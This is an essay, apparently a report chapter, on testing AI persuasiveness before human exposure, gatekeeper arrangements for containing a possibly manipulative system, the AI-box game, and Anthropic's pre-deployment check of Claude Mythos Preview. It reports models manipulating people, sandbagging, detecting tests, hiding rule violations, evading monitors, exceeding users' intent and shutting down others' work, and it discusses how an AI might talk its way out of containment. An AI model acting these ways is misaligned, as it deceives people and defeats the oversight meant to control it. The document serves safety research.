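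The proof that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor depends on assumptions about how training behaves and on dangerous predictors being rare among all possible ones. The researchers have specified what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but have not yet provided a complete method for doing it. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. For example, a person could ask a disinterested predictor which of two messages a particular guard would be more likely to obey, then send the guard that one.

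## Measuring persuasion before people are exposed

The most direct way to measure a system's persuasiveness is to let it talk to people and record what changes. A no-contact period rules this out, so a developer has to start with substitutes. It can score the system's writing with software, let the system argue with other models, compare it with earlier models, or examine its internal calculations. If the results are reassuring, the developer can move on to a small study with people, designed so that even a very persuasive system could do little harm.

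### Scripted tests scored by software

In a scripted test, a program sends the model a fixed set of prompts and other software scores the replies. The score might count factual claims, manipulative techniques, or refusals to write propaganda. These tests are quick, and people need to see only the scores.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides a good check on whether such scores predict effects on people. The team, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then read cards that favoured one side. Two other groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had hidden instructions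 to argue for one side. The instructions also told the model to use manipulative techniques with one of these groups, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other. Everyone then rated their view again.

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a hidden goal. If these counts predicted persuasion, the model should have changed many more minds when told to manipulate. The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the cards or the model switched sides.

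| Topic | After reading cards | After talking to a model with a hidden goal | After talking to a model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The small differences between the last two columns for policy and finance could easily be due to chance. On this measure, the instructions to manipulate made a clear difference only for health.

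Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to change their views in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Even then, how often it used them would be a poor measure of its persuasiveness.

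The scoring software also makes mistakes. It agreed with expert labels on 94.8% of a set of clear examples, but on a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed slightly more with the software than with those raters, but only weakly with either. Better software can't fully solve this problem if people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

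### Models that stand in for people

A developer can also let the system argue with another model that plays a person. For example, the stand-in might have an imaginary $100 and instructions to keep it, and the score would be the amount the system talks it into giving away. Unlike a fixed script, this tests whether the system can adapt to what the other side says. Researchers can also give the system harsher instructions than they could justify if it were talking to a real person.

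Akbulut and colleagues simulated four kinds of people, who were either well or poorly informed and inclined either to accept advice or to resist it. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with them as with real people. When it was instructed to manipulate, the rate was 64.5% with simulated people and 30.3% with real people. When it had only a hidden goal, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. A simulation can therefore distort the persuader's behaviour as well as the listener's reaction.

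Researchers set how stubborn the stand-in is when they write its instructions, but it is also hard to know how stubborn it should be. A system's measured persuasiveness can vary greatly with that choice, and the results don't show how many real people resemble any given stand-in. Language models learn during training to follow instructions, so they might give in to a phrase that any person would ignore. But they don't get tired or lonely, so they may resist a system that would wear a person down.

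A developer can check the stand-ins by testing earlier models on them and seeing whether they rank those models by persuasiveness in the same order as people did. If they do, the developer has some reason to trust how they rank a new model that argues in a similar way. The check would not show how people would react to a kind of argument that no earlier model could produce.

### Comparison with earlier models

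Evaluators can also use results from earlier models to estimate a new model's effect on people from its automated test score. Suppose three earlier models scored 40, 50 and 60 on an automated test and moved people's opinions by 6, 8 and 10 points. A straight line through these results predicts an effect of 11 points for a new model that scores 65. It predicts 16 points for a model that scores 90, but this estimate is much less reliable because the effect could level off or rise sharply above 60.

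The method is therefore most useful for small updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar approach. The company assesses severe risks before it first releases a new leading model. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. It judges this partly from automated tests.

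This could miss a change in persuasion, like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, if it did not show up in other scores. Other scores can also change when persuasion does not. In Google's tests, versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not differ significantly from it in how much they influenced people.

### Reading a model's internal state

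As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular ideas. To build a simple detector, called a probe, they might record the activations for many descriptions of manipulative advisers and many of honest ones. The average difference between the two sets is a pattern they can look for while the model does other tasks.

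The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model, describes several such methods. One translates activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic used these methods to study a few episodes in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. Patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation became active during these episodes, even when the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

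A developer could use the same methods to find out whether a model is planning to mislead the person it is talking to, but they wouldn't show whether the plan would succeed. A clumsy liar might set off the detector every time, while a model that believed its own bad argument might never do so. The detectors also miss things and give false alarms. For example, a pattern linked to manipulation might become active because the model is reading a novel about a con artist. Anthropic found that one of its probes was noisy and agreed only weakly with the translation tool. A developer would have good reason to investigate an alarm, but the absence of alarms is only weak evidence that people would be safe.

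### Ability and inclination

Many automated tests measure a model's inclination to manipulate people, meaning how often it tries. The case for isolation depends more on its ability, meaning how well it would succeed if it tried. A model can have either without the other, so one that rarely tries to manipulate people may still be good at it.

A model's inclination to manipulate depends heavily on its instructions. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro only to help a simulated person reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative technique. The rates were far higher when the model was given a hidden goal or told to manipulate. A developer who tested only the first situation would have seen very little of the manipulation that occurred in the other two.

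Willingness to argue for something harmful is another kind of inclination. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Outside testers working with Google DeepMind sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, but found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. These results can both be correct, because the groups used different prompts and measures. They show that a low rate in one set of tests does not establish that a model is unwilling to do harm.

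None of this shows whether anyone would have believed the model's arguments. Refusals are also a poor guide to ability, because a model that refuses to argue for something may still be able to argue for it well. A developer, or someone who steals the model's weights, can train it further to make it refuse more or less often. To measure ability, testers should tell the model to be as persuasive as possible, and should use a version without the training that makes it refuse. Developers often have such versions already. Anthropic, for example, uses a "helpful only" version of its models for some safety tests.

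### Underperformance and evaluation awareness

A model might still sandbag if it expected a high score to lead to isolation or retraining. Sandbagging is especially hard to spot in persuasion tests because a slightly dull argument about housing policy looks normal. Testers would be more suspicious if a model that solves difficult equations got an easy one wrong.

Models can already adjust an answer to avoid suspicion. In one episode Anthropic describes, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a question it was supposed to work out. It submitted the answer, but gave an unnecessarily wide margin of error so that the result would not look implausibly precise. The model was hiding an unfair advantage, but sandbagging to hide a dangerous ability would require much the same skill.

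A model that behaves differently in tests without being told to must have some idea of when it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. In this suite, an automated auditor puts the model in a wide range of invented situations, such as facing shutdown or discovering wrongdoing at work.

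"Privately" means that the signs were in the model's activations, not in anything it wrote. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then applied the translation tool just before each of the model's replies and checked the descriptions it produced for signs that the model saw the situation as a test. They found awareness in 7.6% of replies, most of it unstated, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. The proportion of conversations is higher because one reply is enough to count the whole conversation, but 71.3% of conversations still showed no unstated awareness.

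Anthropic also examined about 2,700 of the model's replies during real coding work by its staff and found unstated awareness of being tested in only seven. The model therefore seems to distinguish tests from real use to some extent. The comparison is imperfect because the test scenarios involved much higher stakes than ordinary coding, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes conversations with real users might also produce such signs.

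The 29% figure is not the share of conversations in which the model sandbagged, and the suite did not test persuasive ability. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on the scenarios that most often made it suspect a test. But when researchers weakened the activation patterns linked to awareness of being tested in an earlier version, that version misbehaved moderately more often. It became more willing to cooperate with harmful requests, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. This suggests that ordinary test results made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

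Anthropic considers the rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. That is plausible for behaviour that appears in many conversations, but less convincing for a system that would manipulate people only when it was confident that nobody was testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, again reports significant awareness of being tested, which the model does not always put into words.

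A developer could run its persuasion tests with and without suppressing these patterns. If the model argued much better with the patterns suppressed, it was probably holding back. If the scores were the same, the developer would have some reassurance, provided the suppression had worked.

Testers can also underestimate a model that is not deliberately underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute says its own tests may do this, because it often cannot train the models further and does not always build special tools to improve their performance. A competitor or someone who stole the model might do that extra work.

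### A staged study with people

Good results on the substitutes justify a small amount of human contact, but they cannot show how that contact will affect people. Researchers should therefore design the first human study on the assumption that the system may be a very strong persuader. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments are a useful starting point, but a study of a suspect system would need more precautions.

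The topics should be harmless. An invented investment fund is a good choice because nobody can lose money in it. But people are only weakly attached to their opinions about invented funds, so these opinions may be unusually easy to change. Finance was also the topic on which Gemini 3 Pro had its largest effects. Later stages could use real but minor questions, such as whether a town should replace a roundabout.

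Choices involving real money can show whether a conversation affects what people do as well as what they say, but the stakes should be small and reversible. In the finance experiment, participants could keep a small extra bonus ($1 in the US) or stake it on their chosen strategy. After reading cards, 52% staked some of it, compared with 60–62% after talking to the model. In the policy experiment, participants could give part of a $3 bonus to an invented charity. About 12% did so after reading cards and 15% after talking to the model, a difference that could be due to chance.

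The study also needs randomly assigned control groups. One group could read printed arguments, and another could talk to an earlier model whose effects the developer already knows. The choice of control can make a system look stronger or weaker. In the health experiment, the model with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at making people switch sides, and it was worse at strengthening opinions they already held. The cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic.

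At the end of each session, researchers should debrief participants by explaining what was false or one-sided and why. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A quiz can confirm that people understood the explanation, but the system may still be influencing their opinions. Researchers in a staged study should therefore ask for participants' opinions again after the debriefing, then a week and a month later.

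Debriefing participants immediately makes it harder to measure how long the influence would last without a correction. Researchers could delay the debriefing by a few days for some participants. But the delay leaves those participants misled for longer, so it is acceptable only if the topic is harmless and an ethics committee agrees. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the Google DeepMind experiments.

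The researchers should write the stopping rules before the first conversation. They might begin with 20 people and short, slow text messages, then wait a week before inviting anyone else. They should pause the study if participants' opinions move by more than a set amount, if a participant tries to reach the system outside the sessions, or if a participant still defends a false claim after the debriefing. Checking more often produces more false alarms. With five checks at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% when there is no real effect. That is acceptable here because a false alarm only delays the study.

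### How many people the study needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model moves opinions by 5 points more than an earlier one on a scale from 0 to 100. This is slightly more than the 4.6 points by which AI beat elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The calculation assumes the following:

- the two groups are equal in size, and each person has one conversation;
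- final opinions in each group have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of 25 points;
- the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm;
- the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points.

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5% and power of 80%. The study needs 784 people, half of whom would talk to the new model. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take 2,450 people in each group.

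The developer can expose fewer people to the new model by assigning more people to the earlier one. The study would be just as sensitive with 262 people talking to the new model and 786 to the earlier one. The developer can also adjust for what people thought beforehand. If opinions before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 1 − 0.8², or 36%, as many people. With both changes, only about 95 people have to talk to the new model.

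Studies that measure yes-or-no outcomes need more people. In the policy experiment, 34% of those who read cards were willing to sign a petition. A study would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 39%. Akbulut and colleagues detected a rise of this size with about 1,200 in each group, but they could easily have missed it.

A reassuring average in a study of this size is not enough to show that gatekeepers are safe, because the study could easily miss rare, extreme reactions. If none of 95 people does anything drastic, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If a hundred people could each release the system and each had a 3% chance of giving in, a release would be about 95% likely, by the earlier calculation.

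### What developers and testers have published

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed evaluations aimed specifically at manipulation. Its capability threshold is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company tested whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached this threshold in an online study of 610 people in the UK. In the study, 421 people talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. The company found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the level that would trigger an alert.

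The comparison between the two models may not have been very sensitive. If the 421 people were split evenly, each model talked to about 210. Under the assumptions in the sample-size example, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, and it could easily have missed a smaller but still important improvement.

The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues followed in March 2026. It gave more precise results for Gemini 3 Pro and showed that they varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, but the version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dated 17 April 2026 still includes harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse.

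Anthropic's main published results concern a model's inclination to persuade. Its tests of Claude Mythos Preview looked for attempts to push users towards particular views, along with many other kinds of misbehaviour. The company also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for harmful manipulation among other dangers. It says it used their findings in its overall risk assessment, but its description of this testing includes no figures, so readers can't tell how persuasive the testers found the model.

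The UK AI Security Institute has mainly studied models' ability to persuade, through the large experiments on political persuasion. It also found that methods that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate. A developer could therefore automatically check, as another warning sign, whether a model makes more false claims when instructed to persuade. A system that persuaded by selecting only true claims would also escape this check.

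### When isolation should end

A practical condition for ending isolation is that the new model is not much more persuasive than a model people already use without serious harm. The developer should not require it to be less persuasive than human experts, since commercial models already in use would fail that test. The developer should also use the same reference model for every comparison. If it compared each model only with the one before, ten successive increases of 4 points would add up to 40 without any model failing.

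The developer should pass a model only if the evidence rules out a difference larger than a limit set beforehand. The absence of a significant difference is not enough, because a small study will often miss a real one. With 392 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the result. If the limit is 5 points and the new model moves people 1 point more than the reference model, the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5 and the model passes. If it moves them 2 points more, the interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5. The model then fails, even though the difference is not statistically significant, because the true difference could be more than 5 points.

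The model should also have passed the automated tests when strongly instructed to persuade, and suppressing its evaluation awareness should not have made it much more persuasive. If anyone in the human study triggered a stopping rule, there should be an innocent explanation. The developer also needs evidence that the tests as a whole catch enough dangerous systems to make isolation better than shutdown. In the earlier worked example, that meant catching about 65% of them. Testing ordinary models cannot establish the detection rate, because it depends on how the tests perform on very strong persuaders.

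A pass applies only to the model version and conditions the developer tested. A study of 15-minute text conversations with British adults does not show what the model could do with a voice, a memory of earlier conversations, or six months to gain someone's trust. The results for Gemini 3 Pro varied so much by topic and country that even switching from investment advice to health advice could change the test result.

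Repeating a full human study after every round of further training would be impractical, so the developer could rerun the automated tests each time and repeat the human study when those tests show a substantial change. It should also repeat the human study at regular intervals, because the automated tests can miss a change in persuasiveness. Adding voice, long-term memory or much longer conversations should require a new human study whatever the automated tests show.

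## Choosing the first people to talk to the system

A system that nobody ever talks to is no more useful than one in storage, so a developer who means to use it eventually has to let someone talk to it. The first people to do so should be a few members of staff, not paid survey participants. Before a staged study with the public begins, they have to try the conversations and judge whether strangers should have them, without any earlier human experience of the system to guide them.

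Hardly anyone has studied people in the position of talking to a possibly superhuman persuader. The most direct evidence comes from a text-based role-playing game that amateurs have played since 2002.

### The AI-box game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, invented the game because people kept telling him that a superhuman AI would be harmless in a box, since nothing it said could make them let it out. He offered to play the AI, with the sceptic as gatekeeper. The two would talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and he would win if the gatekeeper decided to release him. The main rules are as follows.

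- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist in any way, including refusing without a reason or dropping out of character.
- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- Only a deliberate release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not, and neither does obtaining limited internet access that a real AI could use to escape.
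- The AI player decides what happens in the imagined world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply announce one, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the week passes at once.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has full authority to release the AI and may not consult real friends.
- Neither player reveals what was said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and conclude that they would have held out. The players in the first two games agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and he wrote the full rules afterwards. He says he followed the AI player's rules in those games anyway, and wishes he had thought to set the gatekeeper's rules beforehand.

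Yudkowsky played the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and the second against David McFadzean that July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He checked that they could afford the loss, won the first of these games and lost the next two. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

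Yudkowsky's record is therefore three releases in five games, or one in three once the gatekeepers had serious money at risk. Five games are too few to show that the higher stakes made release less likely. If the stakes made no difference, and three of the five games were going to end in release anyway, there would be a 30% chance that both of the small-stakes games were among the three. The later gatekeepers also differed from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. The one who released him wrote afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods.

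### Later games

Other people have since played both parts. The most active was the forum member Tuxedage, whose write-ups include *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage thought the original rules were too easy on gatekeepers, who could type "k" after every message or read other websites while they waited. The Tuxedage rules require the gatekeeper to pay attention and respond. Another forum post, *ai box log*, prints a whole game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game against a housemate called Ra.

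| AI player | Gatekeeper | Rules and stakes | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not stated | About 6 hours | Kept in |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Yudkowsky's rules | 1 hour 20 minutes | Kept in; the AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Tuxedage's rules; $20 to play and $40 for a release | Not stated | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | Tuxedage's rules, except that the gatekeeper decided the facts of the imagined world; $300 to play and $750 for a release | 2 hours 30 minutes | Kept in |
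| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Tuxedage's rules; same stakes | 5 hours | Kept in |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | Not stated | Released |
| MileyCyrus | Dorikka | Close to Yudkowsky's rules; log published | Planned for 2 hours | Kept in |
| A hobby role-player (2015) | An acquaintance | Tuxedage's rules; most of the log published | Limit of 2 hours 30 minutes | Released |
| Ra | Ra's housemate | Yudkowsky's rules with small changes; no money | About 4 hours | Released |
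| An unnamed beginner | Anonymous | Yudkowsky's rules | 2 hours 20 minutes | Kept in |

Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses, but one of the wins was as gatekeeper, which leaves two wins in five games as the AI. In all, the AI player got out in four of these ten games, or seven of fifteen if Yudkowsky's are included.

### How much the games prove

Seven in fifteen almost certainly overstates how often gatekeepers give in, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. If gatekeepers had won another 100 unreported games, the AI player's success rate would be 7 in 115, or about 6%. Tuxedage also regarded wins by the AI player as the exception.

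The players were also self-selected. Most of the known gatekeepers belonged to online communities where people enjoy strange arguments and try to take them seriously. One commenter on the Tuxedage games suspected that this habit led gatekeepers to release the AI players, and that the general public would be harder to persuade.

Secrecy makes the releases hard to interpret. A gatekeeper might have given in because of a good argument, a hidden bribe or the hope that a release would make people take AI risk more seriously. Readers of the Ra game suggested that a trusted outsider could read each log and report only whether any of these explanations seemed likely. Tuxedage had already asked earlier opponents to read the logs of two games, and they confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Someone reading a log can spot a bribe offered during the game but may not be able to tell why the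 gatekeeper wanted to lose.

Releasing a pretend AI has no terrible consequences, and the sums at stake were mostly small. In the SoundLogic game, all the money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, so a gatekeeper who already approved of the institute might hardly have minded losing. One sceptic offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk him into releasing the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept.

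The rules also deprive gatekeepers of ordinary defences, since a real one could walk out, ask a colleague or take an actual week to think. Another sceptic compared the game to a prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and rarely persuade them to open the gate. That is a fair point about ordinary human persuaders, but inmates probably fail as much because of the prison's procedures as because of the guards' willpower. A guard who wants to free someone usually has to get past other doors and other guards.

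For these reasons, the games cannot show how often a trained gatekeeper would fail, and Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal. But he was answering a narrower claim, that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can always go on refusing. One genuine release by someone who believed this refutes it for that person, and the Ra post was written by someone who had thought it impossible to lose to another human.

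The reply to the sceptics is that a human's success is also evidence about a stronger persuader. Losing a chess game to a club player is good evidence that you would lose to a champion, but beating the club player is weak evidence that you would beat the champion. Ra had about four hours, no superhuman abilities and no way to escape unless the gatekeeper agreed. A real system might talk to the same person for eight hours a day. The comparison isn't exact, because real danger would give a gatekeeper a better reason to refuse than any game can, and real benefits would give her a better reason to agree. Even a few genuine releases in these games would make it hard to defend a security plan that relied on one person's resolve.

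### Separating the talker from the decision

The gatekeeper in the game both talks to the AI and decides whether to release it. A developer can give these jobs to different people. One published proposal would let only designated staff with no other relevant access interact with a new model. Those staff could do nothing for the model except talk to it, and the people able to release it would never hear from it directly.

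This division also makes the talker's job easier. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit beforehand to refusing, whatever happens in the conversation. Someone who has to judge whether the system is safe cannot follow that advice, because a safe system should eventually be let out. The game hides this difficulty because it penalizes gatekeepers only for letting the AI out. In *ai box log*, Dorikka at first refused even winning lottery numbers. MileyCyrus objected that a gatekeeper who trusts no answers wins only by showing that such an AI is useless. If the roles are separate, the talker can refuse every request while other people weigh the test results.

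The people who talk to the system must lack the physical means to release it, as well as the authority. Yudkowsky points out that where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone, even though the janitor has no authority to release anything. Those who talk to the system should therefore use a terminal that cannot reach other systems, and leave their own devices outside.

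A developer also has to choose how many talkers to use. Using one exposes the fewest people, but leaves nobody to notice if she changes. With two in the room, each can see how the other reacts, and either can end the session. The system might win over both, or turn one against the other. Two is still probably better than one, provided that neither can release the system, because the second talker is then a witness but not another person the system could persuade to let it out.

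### Why three approvals may not be three

Suppose that each of three people has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing to release a dangerous system. If any one of them can release it alone, the chance of a release is about 49%. If all three have to agree and their errors are independent, it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The improvement depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that in one case out of ten the system finds an argument that works on 90% of people, and that in the other nine each person has only about a 12.2% chance of giving in. Each person's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all three agree is now

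0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.122³ ≈ 0.075, or 7.5%.

That is more than nine times the earlier figure. If the second and third approvers simply trust the first one's judgement, the chance returns to 20%, the same as with a single approver.

Shared information can have this effect even when everyone is conscientious. If three approvers read the same summary by the same talker, a misleading sentence reaches all of them. If they discuss the case before voting, the most confident person may settle it. Each approver should write down a decision before hearing the others, and should rely on test results rather than anything the system wrote. They will still need some facts in common, and a faulty test could mislead all three, so it helps if at least one of them relies on a test that a different team designed.

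Anders Sandberg proposed a committee of gatekeepers in a July 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky. The committee and an audience would sit together while the AI communicated through a computer link, since people interact faster and in more complex ways face to face. This arrangement would be a poor way to collect independent approvals, because every member would see the same messages and hear the others respond, though it might make the game livelier.

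Yudkowsky's list of possible variants includes committees in which everyone, or only a majority, has to agree. Requiring everyone to agree makes it more likely that a safe system will be rejected. If each of three approvers correctly accepts a safe system 90% of the time, all three will accept it only 73% of the time. Requiring only two approvals raises that to 97%, but it also raises the chance of releasing the dangerous system from 0.8% to 10.4%, again assuming independence. Unanimity makes more sense for a release that nobody can reverse, while two approvals might be enough for a slightly longer session.

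### Screening, time limits and breaks

Being confident of resisting the system is a poor qualification for talking to it. SoundLogic first put his chance of losing at 1%, raised it to 10% after hearing about earlier games, and lost. Alexei estimated 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper in the five-hour game less than 1%. Both held out but said they had come close to giving in. As Alexei told Tuxedage, being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists.

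A good record is only slightly better. SoundLogic had won every previous game as gatekeeper, but someone with a 20% chance of giving in each time would still win five games in a row about 33% of the time. To be 95% confident that a person's chance of giving in was below 5%, a developer would need to see them win 59 games in a row, and those games would only test them against human persuaders.

Some reasons to exclude people are easier to check. Talkers should have no financial interest in the launch and should not come from the team that built the system. Someone who is bereaved or in serious money trouble has more to gain from an AI's promises, and should be able to decline the job without explaining why. The developer should also keep the talkers' names and histories from the system. Tuxedage advises against playing against friends, partly because an AI player who knows the gatekeeper has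 an advantage. Ra, for example, lived with the gatekeeper who lost.

Training may help more than selection. The anonymous gatekeeper believed he might well have lost if Tuxedage had not written so much about earlier games. A developer could let the chosen people practise against human persuaders and older models, then discuss what happened. This would prepare them for known methods, but a new system may find others.

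The games give some support for time limits. Under Yudkowsky's rules, play can continue after two hours if the AI player persuades the gatekeeper to stay, and Ra's housemate gave in after roughly four. Alexei had to leave at the agreed time. Tuxedage thought more time might have produced a release, and decided to ask future gatekeepers to keep at least four hours free. A developer should instead have software close each session after, say, 30 minutes. The talker should be able to leave early but not to extend the session.

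Long conversations wear people out, and a tired person may agree just to make the conversation stop. The Ra post compares the game to a social marathon, after which its author lay with head on desk. Talkers should therefore have a rest day between sessions and someone to talk to who has not met the system. There should also be a delay between any conversation and any decision that follows from it. When readers later asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by his decision to release the AI, he said that after a fair amount of thought he did not, and described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while. One case cannot show how long the delay should be, but a week would add little to months of training.

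Slow procedures can also protect people. The unnamed beginner in the table complained that the game felt like dealing with a bureaucracy, because the gatekeeper kept checking with imaginary colleagues and coming back with questions. Everything took about three times as long, and the AI stayed in. But the gatekeeper gave it access to hospital databases and allowed machines it had designed to be released into the air. Neither counted as letting the AI out under the rules, though a real AI might have needed nothing more. Approvers should therefore treat every new permission as a partial release.

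### Signs that the system has won someone over

The developer should have one outside person watch the talkers and review any decision they influence. She should not report to the people who want to launch the system, and she should not read the conversations, since that would expose her to the same arguments. Instead, she can review session times, requests, changes to permissions and what the talkers tell their colleagues, while software checks that the logs are complete.

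The reviewer will also need to know what each talker thought at the start. The computer scientist Hal Finney suggested to Yudkowsky that the gatekeeper hold a public conversation before the game, so that others could see how firmly he meant to refuse. A developer could record a similar interview before the first session. The questions might cover what access the system should have, what evidence would justify more, and whose advice the talker trusts. The reviewer can repeat the questions every few weeks and compare the answers.

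| Sign | What the reviewer might see | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more access | The talker wants longer sessions, fewer filters or a role in approving release | The restrictions are preventing useful tests |
| Changed loyalties | The talker defends the system's interests or accepts its account over test results | The system is right and the tests are wrong |
| Secrecy | Parts of the log are missing, or the talker won't describe a session | The talker said something embarrassing |
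| Reluctance to end sessions | The talker often runs to the limit or asks to come in on rest days | The work is interesting |

The game encourages secrecy, but real work should not. The Ra post defends the secrecy rule because its writer said things in the game that they would not have said in public. A reader added that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong reason not to give in. People who talk to the system should know from the start that software records every word and that they cannot delete anything. Knowing this may make them more guarded.

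Punishing people for these signs would teach talkers to hide them. The reviewer could respond to a mild sign with two weeks away from the system, on full pay and without blame. If the talker still wants the change afterwards, someone who has never spoken to the system can look for evidence that supports it. An attempt to get around a control is more serious and should permanently end that person's contact with the system. The approvers should also disregard any recommendation the person made since the last interview that raised no concern.

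## What developers do before a new model meets people

In February 2026, Anthropic kept most of its staff from using Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours while it checked whether it was safe to let the model into the company's systems. This is probably the closest a developer has publicly come to a no-contact period. But a few people talked to the model during the check, and Anthropic was worried about damage to its computers, not persuasion.

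### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Anthropic used to let its employees use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. They could run it in tools such as Claude Code, where a model writes and runs programs and can take many steps without asking permission. When early results suggested that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic added a step to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

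For 24 hours, the company kept the first usable version out of these tools and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time, including the following.

- An automated auditor put the model in invented situations, and researchers repeated the audit with its evaluation awareness suppressed.
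- Tests measured how well the model could evade safeguards.
- Researchers checked whether it was sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities.
- They measured how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning.
- The model worked through a week of real coding requests from staff, while software monitored what it did.
- The team reviewed its recent behaviour in training.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

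The assessments found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's. It refused to help with the thefts even under pressure, and when one tester gave it malicious instructions, it told the user about them. Worryingly, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

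The check missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. Over the following weeks, the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In some, the model published internal material that its user had not meant to publish, shut down other people's work, or broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff, but it still considers the check worthwhile.

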